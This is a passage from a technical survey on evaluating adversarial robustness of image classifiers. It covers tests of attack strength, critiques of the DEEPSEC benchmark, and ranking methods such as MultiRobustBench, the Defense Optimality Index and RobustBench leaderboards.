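The same idea can test attacks, even on networks far too large to verify. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) modify a defence so that every tested image has at least one adversarial example within the budget. An attack that can't find any of them is too weak to support a claim that the original defence is robust.

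The test works as follows for each image:

1. Generate one set of random points well inside the perturbation budget and another exactly at its limit.
2. Pass all the points through the defence, except for its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the inner points in one class and the outer points in another. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
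4. Run the original attack on the modified classifier. The outer points are all adversarial examples, so a solution exists.
5. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries. If they succeed as often as the attack, it has shown no real ability to search.

The modified classifier keeps every layer except the last, so a component in those layers that masks gradients will still mask them. The attack's score is the percentage of images on which it succeeds, and the pass mark is 95%.

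Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 defences, all of which were broken by later attacks or by the team itself. Eleven of the evaluations failed the test. For one defence, based on curriculum learning, the original attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images. The team traced this to an error in the evaluation code that changed the model during the attack. After they fixed the error and increased PGD from 20 steps to 75, the test score rose to 100% and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

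Defences with a detector need two versions of the test. The attack has to find an adversarial example that the detector accepts in the normal version, and one that the detector rejects in the inverted version. An attack not designed for the detector may pass one version by luck, but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack on one such defence scored 26% and 63%. A new attack designed for the detector scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

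The two flawed evaluations that passed show some of the test's limits. One used a sound attack but directed it away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label. On images that the classifier already got wrong, the attack could correct the mistake. The test can't detect this error because its modified classifier always labels the original image correctly. For the other evaluation, random points succeeded on more than 75% of the images, so the test was too easy.

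An evaluator can make the test harder by adding more inner points or by moving the decision boundary closer to the outer points. Zimmermann and colleagues tried the second method on a defence whose robust accuracy was 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the test became harder, PGD and APGD succeeded less often, while FAB still succeeded every time. But even a good attack can fail a test that is too hard. They recommend starting with a very hard version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the result with random points.

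An attack that passes the test may still be too weak, because real adversarial examples may be harder to find than planted ones. Four of the improved attacks failed the test but were still useful, since they had greatly reduced the defences' robust accuracy. Their failure suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

The test could also check whether a small ensemble is missing an important attack. An evaluator would run the ensemble and the full pool on the modified classifier, using only a few images to limit computation. If the pool passes and the ensemble fails, the selection has left out an attack needed against this defence. If both fail, the evaluator needs a new attack rather than a different subset.

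## Ranking classifiers and defences with many attacks

Testing a model against a pool of attacks produces a table of results, with one robust accuracy for each attack and budget. To rank models on a leaderboard, an evaluator has to combine each model's results into a single number, and the choice of rule can change which model comes first.

### Four ways to combine the results

The table below uses invented data to compare three models that each label the same ten images correctly before any attack. All the attacks have the same budget.

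| Model | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst attack | Worst case for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| N | 80% | 80% | 70% | 77% | 70% | 30% |
| O | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 10% |

Every attack fools model M on the same four images, but different attacks fool model N on different images. N therefore scores higher than M on average and against the worst single attack, while M scores higher when each image is judged by the attack that works best on it. O also scores higher than M on average, although one attack fools it on almost every image.

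The average describes an attacker who picks an attack at random. It makes sense if the evaluator knows how often each attack occurs in practice, but evaluators rarely know this. It is also easy to inflate, since adding a fourth attack that never fools M would raise M's average to 70%. The worst attack describes an attacker who must use the same attack on every image. The worst case for each image describes an attacker who can choose any attack in the pool for each image, which is usually the right assumption for security. Adding attacks to the pool can lower this last figure but never raise it.

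A robustness curve plots the result of the chosen calculation at every attack budget, so it shows how quickly a model fails as that budget grows. It may not give a ranking, because one model can do better than another at small budgets and worse at large ones.

### DEEPSEC and Carlini's critique

DEEPSEC, the benchmark from the first section, averaged over attacks. In their 2019 paper on it, Ling and colleagues concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective. NAT, a simple form of adversarial training, had the highest average security on CIFAR-10.

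Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, argued that these conclusions were invalid. Stronger attacks had already shown that NAT was less robust than Mądry and colleagues' PGD training under every norm. The averages also mixed threat models and so did not represent any real attacker. A score of 60% meant that attacks failed 60% of the time if the attacker chose l-infinity half the time, l2 45% of the time and l0 5% of the time, then picked a random attack for that norm.

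Carlini also checked four attacks and one defence in the code and found a serious flaw in each. The table compares DEEPSEC's success rates on MNIST with other results for the same attacks.

| Attack | DEEPSEC | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own code, on DEEPSEC's model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | The official version in CleverHans |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published work |
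| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published work |

In 16 runs of DEEPSEC's FGSM code, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Chance can't explain the gap between 30.4% and 66%, but it could explain many of the smaller differences between attacks, for which the paper gave no error bars. The faulty defence was PGD training. Ling and colleagues used a small network, mixed unaltered images into the training data and stopped after 20 epochs instead of 83, which may be why NAT appeared to beat it.

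Some comparisons used different images for different attacks. A one-step attack called LLC had a 39% success rate against PGD training, compared with 16.3% for its stronger iterative version. But the 39% was measured on 134 images that had already fooled an undefended model, and the 16.3% on all 1,000. LLC succeeded on about 52 images and the iterative version on 163.

The most basic objection was that Ling and colleagues computed every attack on an undefended model and then replayed the images on the defended ones. This measures how well attacks transfer but provides little evidence of white-box robustness. Carlini had raised the objection in a GitHub discussion, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019). The DEEPSEC team replied there that they had assumed in their paper an attacker who knows the original model but is unaware of any defence. They added that adaptive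 attacks depend on the attacker's skill, so nobody can prove that a given one is the best, and that their code could attack most defended models if users swapped in the right model file.

The team was right about adaptive attacks, but they could have tested the defences fairly without one by running their existing attacks, unmodified, on each defended model. Carlini answered that the paper should state its restriction in the abstract and beside every general conclusion, because a conference speaker had already cited it as evidence that defences work in the white-box setting.

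A successor platform, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), used the defence designers' own code and weights and reported robustness curves to address these problems. But Croce and colleagues noted that it covered only three l-infinity and two l2 defences on CIFAR-10, left out some of the best attacks, and in a few cases measured higher robustness than the original papers had.

### MultiRobustBench

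Averaging across threat models is less arbitrary if the scores first account for each attack's difficulty. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) did this for 16 defended CIFAR-10 models, using nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, which makes 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. Three types limit the l1, l2 or l-infinity norm. The others shift colours, move pixels (StAdv and elastic attacks), alter the JPEG-compressed image in two ways, or limit LPIPS, a neural-network measure of visual distance.

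Their competitiveness ratio for model h under attack P is

CR = 100 × acc(h, P) / acc*(P),

where acc(h, P) is the model's robust accuracy and acc*(P) is the best accuracy that any model could achieve. Nobody knows this optimum, so the team used the accuracy of a small network, ResNet-18, trained against that particular attack. Suppose the reference accuracies for two attacks are 80% and 20%, and a model achieves 60% and 5%. Its ratios are 75 and 25, so its average score is 50 and its worst-case score is 25.

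The best average score was 67.76, and the best worst-case score was 3.30. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average score and had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images, at about 72%.

A worst-case score of 3.30 means that at least one of the 180 attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 3.3% or less. Dai and colleagues describe this as worse than random guessing, which would give 10%. A program that gave every image the same label would have a worst-case score of at least 10 and would top the leaderboard. The low scores are good evidence that each model is severely weak against at least one attack in the pool, but they are a poor basis for choosing between models that score 3.30 and 3.04, because each score depends on a single attack and would change if the team had stopped at a lower attack strength.

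The scores for each type of attack are more useful than the overall average. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. The best average ratio for any model was only 38.48 against elastic attacks and 50.35 against StAdv. Neither result came from one of the top three models on the average leaderboard, so a user worried about geometric changes would choose a different model.

Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, mainly because of elastic attacks. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average to 69.14 and had little effect on the worst case. The paper calls 69.14 a new best, but it may be too high because the team measured it with weaker lp attacks than they used for the leaderboard.

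The other measure, the stability constant, is meant to detect sudden drops in accuracy between attacks of similar difficulty. It divides the difference in a model's accuracy under two attacks by the difference in their difficulty, and keeps the largest ratio. One attack must be from the model's training, and the difficulties may differ by at most three points. The model with the best average score has a constant of 1,901. Since two accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, the two attacks that produced this ratio must differ in difficulty by less than 0.06 points. Retraining the reference networks could easily change such a small difference, so the constant is probably too noisy to rank models.

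### The defence frontier and the Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues tried to avoid the choice of a single budget. They ran their 12,000-query ensembles on 30 defences and saved the smallest successful change for each image. The defence frontier is an imaginary model that resists every image as well as the best real model does:

d*(x) = max over all models f of d(x; f),

where d(x; f) is the smallest change that the ensemble found for image x on model f. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) compares areas under robustness curves:

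DOI(f) = AUREC(f) / AUREC*,

where AUREC* is the area under the frontier's curve. Both areas run from zero to the budget at which the frontier's robust accuracy reaches 0%. A higher DOI means a more robust model.

No model's distance can exceed the frontier's, so this range covers every curve in full. The DOI is therefore a model's average distance divided by the frontier's. The invented example below gives distances in units of 1/255.

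| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | DOI | DOI with the range cut at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 75% | 50% | 78% |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 29 | 25% | 79% | 72% |
| Frontier | 9 | 9 | 9 | 29 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

B has the higher DOI only because it resists a very large change to image 4. If the area is measured only up to 8/255, A ranks first. With the index, nobody has to choose a single budget, but it includes budgets that may not matter to the user, some of them large enough for the changes to be obvious to a person.

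The value also depends on which models are in the pool. Adding a model that withstood changes of up to 28/255 on every image would double the frontier's average distance and halve both scores. B would remain ahead of A because the two scores share a denominator. DOIs are therefore comparable within a pool but not between pools.

Stronger attacks can raise a model's DOI, which can't happen with robust accuracy. Under l0, one CIFAR-10 model's score rose from 60.8% to 64.6% when the ensemble grew from 4,000 to 12,000 queries, because the extra queries lowered the frontier by a larger proportion than the model's own curve. A defence that masks gradients could have the opposite effect, raising the frontier and making every other model look worse.

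### When robustness curves cross

Some real models swap ranks as the budget grows. Under l2 AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the Wang model has a robust accuracy of 71.1% at the standard budget of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for the Maini model. Yet the Maini model has a slightly higher DOI (60.4% against 59.5%) because it is more robust at larger budgets.

Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of curves that crossed beyond the standard budget under l-infinity, but there are probably more, judging by their scores. On ImageNet, for example, the Rodriguez-Munoz model has the highest robust accuracy at 4/255 but only the fourth-highest DOI. A model that has lower accuracy at the standard budget can have a larger total area only if its curve is higher at another budget.

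The team also ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten different budgets. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Under l-infinity, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places. These shifts are a good reason not to rely on one budget, but they exaggerate the practical differences. Eight of the CIFAR-10 models have l2 DOIs between 55.7% and 59.5%, so a small change in accuracy can move a model several places. At very small budgets, the order mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images, and at very large ones it depends on the few images that models still classify correctly.

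Changing the norm has a clearer effect. The table shows where five CIFAR-10 models rank by DOI out of 20.

| Model | Norm used in training | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal (the stronger of two) | l-infinity | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Jiang | l1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Rade (l2 version) | l2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Maini | l1, l2 and l-infinity | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Zhong (TRADES version) | l0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

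No single ranking is fair to all five. The norm matters less on ImageNet, where three models by Singh rank in the top four under every norm.

### The current RobustBench leaders

RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has reported for each. The table shows the top models Croce and colleagues listed in May 2026, labelled by designer.

| Leaderboard | Leader | No attack | Robust accuracy | Runner-up |
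|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | Wang, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | Xu, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% | 59.56% |

The runner-up on the first three leaderboards uses MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a trained network to suppress small variations in its intermediate values. MeanSparse seemed to set new records under AutoAttack. Evaluators then reran APGD, using BPDA for the added operation. RobustBench gives both results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

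| Base model | Base model, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson (CIFAR-10) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng (CIFAR-10) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Wang (CIFAR-100) | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, MeanSparse appeared to add one to two points of robustness but ended up slightly less robust than the network it was meant to improve. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, still gives the older AutoAttack score of 87.28% for the l2 version, while RobustBench's model list has 84.33%.

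Other corrections were larger. A defence by Kang and colleagues, based on a neural differential equation, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Its score fell to 64.20% when it was tested on images made by running APGD on the ordinary network it was built from. It ranked 16th in the April 2026 table, but would have ranked fifth on its AutoAttack score alone. The largest correction was to the k-winners-take-all model from the first section, which lost 11.1 points.

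Of the 99 entries in that table, 16 have a best-known score below their AutoAttack score. For 11 of these, all adversarially trained networks with no extra mechanism, the difference is at most 0.13 points. The other five, which all add something to the network or combine several networks, have differences of 0.37 to 11.1 points. A3's gains on leading adversarially trained models are also tiny. But the figures cover only the attacks people chose to run and report, so an unchanged score may mean that nobody has tried very hard to lower it.

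### When a ranking supports a choice

A user choosing between two models should start with the norm and budgets that matter for the application. If one model's curve is higher throughout that range, the choice doesn't depend on the exact budget. If the curves cross within the range, the user has to decide which budgets matter more, and summarising each curve by the area under it can hide the crossing.

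The gap should also be larger than chance could explain. On ImageNet, the leader is ahead by 0.12 points, which is six images out of the 5,000 that Croce and colleagues use for this test. The 0.61-point gap at the top of the CIFAR-10 l-infinity table is somewhat better evidence. If the two models differ on 10% of the 10,000 test images, the standard error of the gap is about 0.3 points. A user with the results for each image can calculate the standard error directly.

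A reliable gap between models may not show which training method is better. Gowal and colleagues trained three networks of different sizes with the same method and 100 million synthetic images. RobustBench lists the networks' robust accuracies as 66.10%, 63.38% and 58.50%, so the choice of network alone can account for more than seven points. Researchers comparing methods therefore need networks of the same size and the same training data, though someone choosing a model to deploy can ignore this.

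*VanillaBench* found that robust CIFAR-10 models were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on unaltered images than normally trained networks of the same design. A user who expects few attacks might reasonably choose a model ranked lower for robustness.

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save computation when testing a new model against an established one. The evaluator first runs the 4,000-query ensemble on the new model. If the new model's curve is below the established model's 12,000-query curve, the evaluator can reject the new model, because more queries can only lower its curve. This assumes that the established model's score is sound. If that model masks gradients, its true robustness may be much lower than its score, and the evaluator could reject the better model.

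Every comparison of attack results has this weakness, because a new attack could lower either score. The order is settled only if one model's proven minimum accuracy under attack exceeds the other's measured accuracy. RobustBench includes a network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, which is higher than the 29.35% measured for the Wang and Zhang model from the first section. No future attack at this budget can reverse that order on these test images. However, many users would still choose the Wang and Zhang model, because it labels 92.80% of unaltered images correctly, compared with only 44.73% for the certified network.
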